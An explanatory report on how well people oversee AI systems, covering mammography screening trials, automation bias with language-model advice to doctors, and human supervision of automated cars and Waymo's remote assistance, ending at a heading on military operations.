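European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial, led by Kristina Lång of Lund University, tested whether software could pick out the images that need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to ordinary double reading. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe how the AI-supported arm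 worked:

1. The software, Transpara, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.
3. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were told to show these marks only after reading the images themselves.
4. The radiologists cleared the woman, recalled her for more tests or referred the case to a meeting of two radiologists. Their instructions were to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

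If the software failed to score an examination, two radiologists read it as usual.

The researchers showed the score first because they hoped that radiologists would hesitate before recalling a woman with a low score and look harder at an image with a high one, which they call a "beneficial bias". They hid the marks until the end, which gave the radiologists a chance to form their own view of where a tumour might be.

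| | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| – per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| – per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The AI-supported arm had 44.2% fewer readings and a 29% higher number of cancers detected (95% interval 9% to 51%). It also had 83 more recalls, made up of 76 more cancers and only seven more false positives.

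Despite their instructions, the radiologists recalled only 39% of the 655 examinations that the software placed in the highest risk group. If they had recalled every woman in that group, many more healthy women would have come back for tests.

MASAI compared two ways of organising a clinic, but no group of women had their mammograms read by software alone, so the trial can't show what share of the software's errors the radiologists caught. It also used only one AI product and one maker's mammography machines. Of the 16 radiologists, 14 had more than five years' experience in screening, so a clinic with less experienced readers might get different results.

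### Did MASAI reduce interval cancers?

An *interval cancer* is a breast cancer that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last one. These are cancers that screening should have caught, or that grew quickly afterwards. Counting them matters because a programme can find more tumours without helping anyone, if the extra ones would never have caused harm.

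MASAI mainly tested whether AI-supported screening was *non-inferior* to double reading, meaning that its interval cancer rate was not higher by more than a margin fixed in advance, which was 20%. To pass, the whole 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates had to lie below 1.20. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report a ratio of 0.88, with an interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI-supported screening narrowly passed.

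To show a reduction, the whole interval would also have had to lie below 1. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "12 per cent fewer interval cancers", which matches the trial's counts of 82 and 93 but is not an established effect of the AI. A European expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, calls the difference nonsignificant. In absolute terms, the best estimate is 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with an interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

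Sensitivity, the share of all known cancers (including interval cancers) that screening found, was significantly higher in the AI arm, at 80.5% (338 of 420), than in the control arm, at 73.8% (262 of 355). Most of the improvement came from the extra cancers found at screening. If the AI arm had had as many interval cancers as the control arm (93), its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%.

Screening with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings, fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have gone undetected for at least two years. Finding them early is valuable if they are dangerous, and there is some reason to think many were. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and screening with AI did not find more of the lowest-grade *in situ* cancers, which have not spread into surrounding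 tissue and may never do so. The next screening rounds should show whether women screened with AI have fewer advanced cancers.

### PRAIM: radiologists chose when to use AI

The German PRAIM study was larger than MASAI but did not randomise anyone. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on examinations of 461,818 women at 12 sites. The research team included staff from Vara, which makes the software.

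Two radiologists read each examination, and each could choose between an AI-supported viewer and an ordinary one. The AI viewer labelled the least suspicious examinations "normal". It also had a *safety net* for highly suspicious ones. If a radiologist cleared such an examination, an alert appeared with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist had to accept or reject the alert. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer.

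Some radiologists read the "normal" examinations in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer could not at first enlarge all four images together. This left more of the women with cancer in the comparison group. The researchers learned about the habit during data collection and had to change their planned analysis.

They estimated the probability that each examination would be read with AI, given its pair of readers and whether the software had classified it as normal. They then used overlap weighting, which gives most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be read with or without AI. An examination with a 90% probability of being read with AI counts for 0.1 if it was read with AI and 0.9 if it was not.

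| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before adjustment | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after adjustment | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, before adjustment | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, after adjustment | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment more than doubled the difference in detection and reversed the difference in recalls. Eisemann and colleagues checked the method in several ways, including a test with a sham treatment, which showed no effect, as expected. Even so, PRAIM's claim that AI found more cancers without more recalls depends on a statistical model rather than random assignment, as in MASAI. PRAIM is more useful as evidence that the approach can work with 119 radiologists and machines from five manufacturers.

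PRAIM also offers weak evidence of automation bias. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations labelled normal and 30 seconds on those without a label. In the AI group, they found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations that the software considered normal, or 0.13 per 1,000. Readers in the comparison group, who did not use the AI viewer, found 25 among 107,164 such examinations, or 0.23 per 1,000. The label may have made radiologists in the AI group look less carefully, but the cancer counts are small and the two groups of readers differed.

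This matters for a proposal to stop reading such examinations. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that this would remove 56.7% of the reading work and that detection would still be 16.7% higher than without AI. But the calculation can't include cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed. The study required only 200 days of follow-up, so most interval cancers had not had time to appear.

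### Alerts that clinicians override

Clinicians can also reject correct warnings. PRAIM's radiologists saw 2,233 safety-net alerts and rejected 1,156 (52%). The 1,077 they accepted led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but that may be too strong, because a second radiologist also read each examination and might have flagged some of them.

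Because of verification bias, nobody yet knows how many rejected alerts pointed to a real cancer. The researchers plan to check the rejected cases for later cancers after two to three years.

Rejection rates can be much higher for warnings about prescriptions. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. Those figures are old, and a high rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because many of the alerts were irrelevant to the patient. But clinicians who dismiss dozens of useless warnings a day may start dismissing the useful ones too. PRAIM limited this risk by triggering alerts for only 1.5% of examinations and showing them only to radiologists who had already decided nothing was wrong.

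### When a language model gives doctors wrong advice

In the 2023 mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists. Researchers have since found similar effects with language models, whose fluent text can be harder to check than a mark on an image. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer to software more when its output is harder to verify.

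*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

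Graders who didn't know which advice each doctor had received scored the doctors' reasoning. The average was 84.9% for doctors given error-free advice and 73.3% for those whose advice contained errors in three cases. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points, with an interval from 8.3 to 19.7. If the errors affected only those three cases, the drop on them was about twice as large. Training and freedom to ignore the advice were evidently not enough to protect the doctors from its errors. But no group worked without AI, so the trial doesn't show whether the doctors would have done better without it.

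*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a remedy in a later trial with a similar design. The 72 doctors saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three of six cases. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a traffic-light signal and a score for each recommendation, averaged from the ratings of three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with an interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

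The result is promising, but the researchers inserted the errors themselves. Other models may easily detect an inserted error but still share a mistake that ChatGPT makes on its own. In that case the light would be green, and doctors might trust the wrong answer more than they would have without the light.

The form of the advice may also matter. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports that doctors who saw a model's standard answer to radiology cases were 5.0 points more accurate than doctors without it, and those who saw a list of possible diagnoses were 2.5 points more accurate, but both differences could be due to chance.

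### Citations that make a wrong answer convincing

Many medical chatbots now cite their sources so that doctors can check the answers. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports before it answers. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each question alone, they saw CORA's answer and citations, judged whether the citations supported it, and could change their own answer.

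Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. The published counts also make it possible to work out how well they checked CORA:

| | Final answer right | Final answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right | 577 | 67 | 644 |
| CORA wrong | 31 | 61 | 92 |
| Total | 608 | 128 | 736 |

The physicians caught 34% of CORA's errors and rejected about 10% of its right answers. CORA alone was right 87.5% of the time, so on these questions the physicians' checking increased the number of errors from 92 to 128. As in many of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people did better with AI than without it, but worse than the AI alone. This doesn't mean that CORA should treat patients by itself, because much of a dermatologist's work is selecting the relevant facts and listing the possible answers, and multiple-choice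 questions provide both.

Citations strongly influenced physicians, whether CORA was right or wrong. When a physician was wrong and CORA was right, the physician switched to CORA's answer in 77% of cases if at least one citation seemed to support it, and in 34% if none did. When the physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did.

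These last groups are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. Physicians who already found an answer persuasive may have been more likely to judge that its source supported it, although they were told to judge the two separately. Giving physicians the same wrong answer with and without a plausible citation would test the effect directly.

Doctors may behave differently with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot called PreA in clinics. Doctors who had its help wrote notes almost indistinguishable from those of doctors who didn't. The researchers take this as strong evidence that doctors were not copying its output. It is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the notes would also have been similar if doctors had ignored the chatbot, and the similarity doesn't show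 whether they would have noticed a serious error.

### Advice during the visit, sign-off afterwards, or a trial batch

At Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, software checks the clinician's work. AI Consult, which uses an OpenAI model, reviews the record as the clinician fills it in and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician makes the final decision. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), a study by researchers at Penda and OpenAI, compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool.

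Like PRAIM's safety net, this arrangement lets the clinician form a view before seeing the software's feedback. The study's main weakness is that its reviewers relied on written records, which can make care look better than it was if the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller notes. The study found no clear difference in patients' reported recovery.

Google has tested having doctors review the work of its research chatbot, AMIE, which interviews patients but is not allowed to give them individual medical advice. AMIE writes a summary, a proposed diagnosis and a plan, which a primary-care doctor edits and approves before the patient receives anything. Vedadi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, compared AMIE with nurse practitioners, physician assistants and doctors who worked under the same restriction. In 60 scenarios with actors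 as patients, AMIE took better histories and proposed better plans than these clinicians, and the decisions after sign-off were better. Doctors spent less time supervising AMIE than a full consultation had taken in earlier research.

The comparison favoured AMIE because clinicians don't normally interview patients without being allowed to advise them. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison probably underestimates what clinicians can do. Sign-off also makes omissions hard to catch. If the chatbot never asks about a medicine, nothing in a tidy summary shows the doctor that the question was missed.

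For routine tasks such as renewing prescriptions, a health service could instead have doctors review an initial batch of the software's decisions and then let it work alone. However, a small batch can't rule out rare errors. If doctors check 250 renewals and find no dangerous errors, the true rate of dangerous errors could still be as high as about 1.2%, or 120 in every 10,000. The doctors may also have missed some errors, and the first patients may have simpler cases than later ones. The service should therefore keep checking a random sample of decisions after the initial review and have the software refer uncertain cases to a doctor.

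### Loss of skill in colonoscopy

Bainbridge warned that automation erodes the skills of the people who supervise it, but there was little direct evidence of this in medicine until 2025. That year, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues published *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a study of four Polish centres that had started using software to highlight polyps during colonoscopies. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without the software, in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

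They measured the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. It fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points with an interval from 1.6 to 10.5. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. One explanation is that they had come to rely on the software to highlight polyps and searched less carefully without it.

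The study was observational, so other changes may explain the drop. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the centres did far more colonoscopies after the software arrived (1,382 compared with 795), and that tired or hurried doctors could find fewer adenomas. The patients may also have differed. Even with the software switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before they had it. Either the loss of skill was large enough to cancel out the software's help, or something else lowered detection whether or not the software was on.

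Three months is also a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill, and a change in attention seems more likely. The distinction matters because a doctor who has stopped searching carefully might recover after a reminder or a few sessions without AI, while lost skill would require retraining. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without the software for a year, then compare them on examinations done without it.

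MASAI can't answer the same question for radiologists, because it did not test how well they read mammograms without AI after working with it. A screening programme could find out by regularly asking its radiologists to read old mammograms with known outcomes and no AI scores.

### What European and American rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The article specifically says they should be able to remain aware of automation bias. It does not set a minimum share of errors that they must catch, so a developer can provide an override button and a warning without showing that clinicians detect errors.

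Medical software generally counts as high-risk if European device law requires an outside body to assess it. The duties for such products were due to apply from August 2027, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028. Until then, the main European safety rules for this software are those for medical devices.

A 2016 US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, which excludes mammography systems like those in MASAI and PRAIM. It must work with medical information and give recommendations to a health professional, not a patient. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

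The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. It had previously said that exempt software should offer a choice of options. Under the new guidance, it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

A developer could use citations to formally meet the condition that professionals be able to review the basis for a recommendation, yet clinicians might still rely on the software almost as much as before. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians read CORA's citations and still gave up 15 of 23 right answers when a source seemed to support a wrong one. Only a test with planted errors would reveal this reliance.

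## Drivers, test operators and remote staff checking automated cars

A person checking an automated car may have only seconds to catch an error before it causes a crash, whereas a doctor who doubts an AI's report can reread it. *Test operators* are employees who sit behind the wheel while a company develops its software. *Supervising drivers* are private owners who use partial automation, such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. *Remote assistants* work in an office and answer queries sent by cars with nobody at the wheel.

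| | Test operator | Supervising driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they see | The road, and often a screen with the software's view | The road and the dashboard | Images from the car, once it sends a request |
| What they can do | Steer, brake or switch the software off | Steer, brake or switch the software off | Answer a question or suggest a path, which the car can reject |
| Time to act | Seconds, often without an alert | Seconds, often without an alert | Usually seconds, while the car waits or keeps driving |

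Test operators and supervising drivers are on the loop, while a remote assistant is in the loop only when the car sends a question and waits for the answer.

### The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the US, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The news site Smart Cities Dive and *Blind Spot*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describe the last seconds:

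| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The software detected Herzberg. It then kept changing its classification of her and restarted its tracking each time, so it could not predict her path. |
| 1.5 seconds | Herzberg was partly in the car's lane. The software planned to steer round her as if she were standing still. |
| 1.2 seconds | The software recognised that a collision was imminent. Uber had disabled its emergency steering and braking because they behaved erratically, so it could only slow the car gradually. |
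| 0.2 seconds | The software alerted the operator, who grabbed the wheel. |

The car was travelling at about 40 miles an hour, or 18 metres a second. The software detected Herzberg from about 100 metres away but alerted the operator only when the car was less than 4 metres from her.

The operator had been driving for about 19 minutes and was watching a video on her phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. At that speed, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes hard can stop within about 50 metres, but a person might not have seen Herzberg in the dark as early as the sensors did.

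The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and a lack of measures against complacency. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber had cut its test crews from two people to one less than five months before the crash, and that its self-driving unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. Uber had also set up the car so that Volvo's automatic emergency braking switched off whenever the test software was driving. This left one person's attention as the only protection against errors the software did not recognise in time.

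Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Prosecutors had already decided not to charge Uber.

### Why disengagement counts are a poor measure of safety

A *disengagement* happens when a test operator takes over or the software returns control. For years, California published annual counts from companies testing there, and journalists often ranked the companies by miles per disengagement.

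The count mixes the software's errors with the operators' habits. Suppose two fleets drive the same distance on similar roads, with these invented results:

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous errors by the software | 100 | 100 |
| Errors the operators caught | 95 | 50 |
| Unnecessary takeovers | 200 | 20 |
| Disengagements | 295 | 70 |
| Dangerous errors nobody caught | 5 | 50 |

Fleet B has less than a quarter as many disengagements as Fleet A, but its operators miss ten times as many dangerous errors. Until the first crash, an operator who watched videos all day would have an excellent record, because they would rarely take over from the system.

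Companies can also lower their count of takeovers by testing on easy roads or by leaving out takeovers they decide were not necessary for safety. Cars without anyone at the wheel have no operator to take over, so their requests for remote help do not appear in the count. A more useful record would include the reason for each takeover and a simulation of what the car would have done without it.

### How long drivers need to take over

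Researchers usually measure takeover time from the alert, or from the appearance of a hazard, to the driver's first braking or steering. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. At 108 kilometres an hour (30 metres a second), a car travels 81 metres in that time. Hard braking adds about 64 metres, so the car needs roughly 145 metres to stop.

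Drivers took longer to take over when they were holding a phone or looking away from the road. They were faster in urgent situations and when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. An owner whose car has driven without trouble for months lacks that recent practice and may well be slower than these averages suggest.

Drivers also vary widely in how long they take to resume control. In a simulator study, people asked to take over without any urgency needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017, *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*). At 30 metres a second, the slowest would have travelled about 770 metres.

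Drivers also need time to regain full control after they touch the wheel. In another simulator study, *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering.

In most of these experiments, people get a clear signal to take over. FSD can make a mistake without giving a signal, so the driver must first notice the mistake. Takeover times measured from an alert don't include the time this takes.

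### Tests of driver monitoring

Carmakers try to keep drivers attentive while they supervise an automated car by measuring pressure on the steering wheel or tracking the driver's face with a camera. A driver who rests a hand on the wheel can satisfy a pressure sensor while reading a message. A camera can detect that the driver is looking down, but a driver who faces the road may still be thinking about something else.

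In March 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, published ratings of the safeguards in 14 partial-automation systems. It tested whether the systems detected drivers who looked away or took their hands off the wheel, and how quickly their warnings escalated. It rated one system acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor, including Tesla's Autopilot and FSD. The ratings measure how well the systems meet the institute's design criteria, not how many crashes they prevent, and carmakers have since updated their software.

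Tesla now monitors drivers mainly with a cabin camera. According to the owner's manual, as reported in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), this monitoring does not activate when the camera is covered, the light is poor, or sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. In July 2026, someone in British Columbia filmed a driver in large sunglasses who appeared to be asleep at about 100 kilometres an hour, with two children in the car.

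A carmaker could test its driver-monitoring camera in the same way as a human check. Volunteers on a closed track would look at a phone, close their eyes or put on sunglasses, and testers would record how often the system detected this and how many seconds it took. The testers would also need to count false alarms, because drivers annoyed by needless warnings may look for ways to defeat the camera.

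### The US investigations into Tesla

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has been investigating Tesla's driver assistance since 2021. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars because the controls on Autopilot, its older system, did not do enough to prevent misuse. Digital Trends reports that Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but carried out the recall voluntarily. Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked.

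In October 2025, the agency began investigating traffic violations by cars using FSD, including running red lights. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, in *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), counts 58 reports, with 14 crashes and 23 injuries, and says Tesla had updated its software that week.

In another investigation, NHTSA (2026) is examining whether FSD can detect when glare, dust or fog impairs its cameras, and whether it then alerts the driver "with sufficient time to respond". In March 2026, after nine crashes, one of them fatal, the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million cars. An engineering analysis usually comes before a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. Tesla has updated the detection system, but the update might have prevented only three of the nine crashes, according to CBT News' *NHTSA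 escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*. NHTSA asked Tesla for more data in July, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

It is often hard to tell whether the person or the software caused a crash. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through cones and flares on a closed Californian freeway and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active, according to Digital Trends.

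In another case, described in Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*, a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman after the driver apparently overrode Autopilot. The NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down. A supervising driver can add errors as well as catch them. A carmaker can't prevent this simply by disabling the pedal, because the driver may need it to escape danger.

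Courts can divide the blame. In August 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a 2019 crash involving Autopilot and awarded about $243 million against it. A federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026.

### From a robotaxi's question to its decision

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, answered for the driverless-truck company Aurora that its trucks must stay safe even if nobody replies, for example by pulling off the freeway. Waymo's letter of 17 February gives a fuller account of how a request proceeds:

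1. The car meets an ambiguous situation and sends a question. It may do this even if it is confident enough to continue.
2. Waymo's system assigns the request to a free agent who has passed a test for that type of request.
3. The agent reviews it and sends an answer or suggests a path. The car keeps control of its driving in the meantime, and usually resolves the question before the answer arrives.
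4. If it still needs the advice, the car checks it against current conditions and then follows, delays or rejects it.
5. The agent returns to the pool and waits for a request from any car.

In one video that Waymo cites, an agent suggested a route, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to enter it. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make space. The agent then suggested rejoining the road, and the car did so.

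Waymo says that a remote agent's answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, including thinking time. The signal typically takes 150 milliseconds each way from its American centres and 250 from abroad. Agents do not watch for hazards or brake for the car, so the software alone must respond if a cyclist suddenly swerves.

Companies differ in how far they let remote staff drive the cars. Tesla told Markey that its remote staff can, as a last resort, drive a robotaxi at up to 10 miles an hour. A delayed picture matters more in remote driving because a person is steering. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but says it has used it only in training.

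### How many cars each agent covers

Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time, at centres in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. Its fleet of just over 3,000 cars worked out to about 43 per agent, including cars that were parked or charging. By November 2026, a recall covered all 4,488 of its cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). With 70 agents still on duty, that would be about 64 cars each, though Waymo may have hired more agents.

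Such a small staff doesn't by itself prove that the cars handle the vast majority of situations without asking for human input, although Human Progress (2026) argues that it does. Waymo's cars drove more than 4 million miles a week, or about 340 miles for each hour that an agent was on duty. If each request took 30 seconds, an agent working without a pause could answer 120 an hour, or about one for every three miles driven. The true rate is probably much lower, because agents need breaks and spare time for busy periods. But the staffing level would allow several answers on an average ten-mile trip, and it can't be used to estimate how many questions cars resolve before an agent answers.

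### Markey's objections and Waymo's replies

The main complaint in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) is that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars need help. In its letter, Waymo calls the figure a trade secret and says the raw number of requests is a poor guide to performance because the cars resolve most of them alone. That is a good reason to also publish how many answers from remote staff changed a car's plan, but it doesn't justify withholding both figures.

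The senator also objects that about half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. Waymo replies that it trains them on the road rules of the places where its cars operate, tests them for each task and retrains them every six months. A US team handles the most complex events, such as collisions. A licence shows that someone once passed a general driving test, so an agent's error rate on real requests would be better evidence of competence. Waymo says it measures correctness but gives no figures.

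The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. Waymo argues that distance matters less than the quality of the network and that its cars keep driving safely while they wait. Assistance from abroad does involve a longer delay, but an extra tenth of a second matters little when the whole exchange takes several seconds.

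Waymo also points to a 2025 audit by the testing company TÜV SÜD, which found that Waymo's program followed an industry guide to best practice. The auditors looked at training and daily operations, but an audit of procedures does not show how many wrong answers the agents give. Waymo's claim of 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 127 million miles does not show this either, because it covers the whole service. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's use of remote staff.

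### A wrong answer beside a school bus

The companies assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026 shows that this protection can fail. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the incident.

An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. After three other vehicles passed the bus, the car sent remote assistance the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle went by before an agent in Michigan answered "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, but nobody was hurt.

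The wrong answer clearly played a part, although the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. Markey asks in his report whether the agent had an American licence, but the agent was in Michigan, so Waymo's use of overseas staff does not explain this error. The agent may have misread the picture, seen an outdated one, or taken the passing traffic as a sign that the bus was not loading.

Waymo's car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there. It is harder for the car to reject an agent's answer to a question it sent because its own assessment was uncertain. In such cases, Waymo could require a second agent to independently confirm a "no" before the car moves, which would add a few seconds of waiting.

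Other school-bus violations may have had different causes. Texas officials had counted at least 19 in Austin before Waymo's December 2025 recall, but it is mostly unclear from public accounts whether the cars had requested help. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the software remedy had worked, because most of the incidents it was reviewing had happened after the remedy. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March (Reuters, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026).

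### The San Francisco power outage

Remote assistance can also fail when too many cars need help at once. In December 2025, a fire cut power to much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights. The cars blocked streets and held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes, and staff had to retrieve at least 63 of them in person, according to Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* (2026).

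Waymo said afterwards that its cars could treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, and that they had crossed more than 7,000 junctions where the lights were out that day. But some cars first sent remote staff requests for confirmation, and the sudden increase in requests created a backlog.

A staffing level that works on a normal day can be far too low in an emergency. Suppose 700 cars send requests for help at the same moment, 70 agents are free and each answer takes 30 seconds. The last car gets its answer after five minutes. If cars reach another traffic light that is out and send new requests before then, the queue grows. Hiring more agents would help, but a company also needs to test what its cars do when nobody answers, because a car that stops safely for its passenger can still block an ambulance.

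### Rules on drivers and remote staff

California requires companies that test driverless cars to train their remote operators, and the robotaxi company Zoox told Markey that it follows this rule. Since July 2026, a state law has also required a voice link that lets emergency workers beside a driverless car speak to remote staff. These rules do not cover FSD, which counts as driver assistance and leaves the driver responsible. There are no federal standards for remote assistance.

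The state can also make a company go back to using test operators. In November 2026, California barred driverless Waymo cars from its freeways after several had entered construction zones. Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere but continued tests with trained staff behind the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 distinguishes self-driving cars that may signal a person to take over from those that never do. In the first kind, this person, called the "user-in-charge", is generally not liable for how the car drives itself but must respond to a takeover signal. Cars without a user-in-charge need a licensed operator to oversee their journeys. Drivers using systems that they must supervise remain responsible for driving. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second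 half of 2027.

The EU has required a distraction warning in all new cars since July 2026. Above 50 kilometres an hour, the system must warn a driver who looks down for about 3.5 seconds, during which a car at 30 metres a second travels 105 metres. A car with an approved system that lets the driver stop watching the road on motorways must normally give the driver at least ten seconds to take over before it begins to stop by itself, nearly four times the average takeover time in the experiments. EU rules for fully automated vehicles allow remote staff to intervene but not to drive. The Dutch regulator provisionally approved FSD in April 2026, and Digital Trends expected an EU-wide vote in December at the earliest.

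In July 2026, **China** published its first mandatory standard for cars that drive themselves under some or all conditions. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and covers hazard response, interaction with the driver and independent testing. Guidance from the transport ministry in 2023 called for at least one remote safety operator for every three robotaxis with no one at the wheel. Human Progress says this requirement has since loosened. At the 2023 ratio, Waymo's February fleet would have needed about 1,000 people on duty instead of 70 if every car had been in service. That many people could have cleared the queue in San Francisco much faster, but in Austin an agent was available and gave the car the wrong answer.

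## Officers checking AI recommendations in military operations

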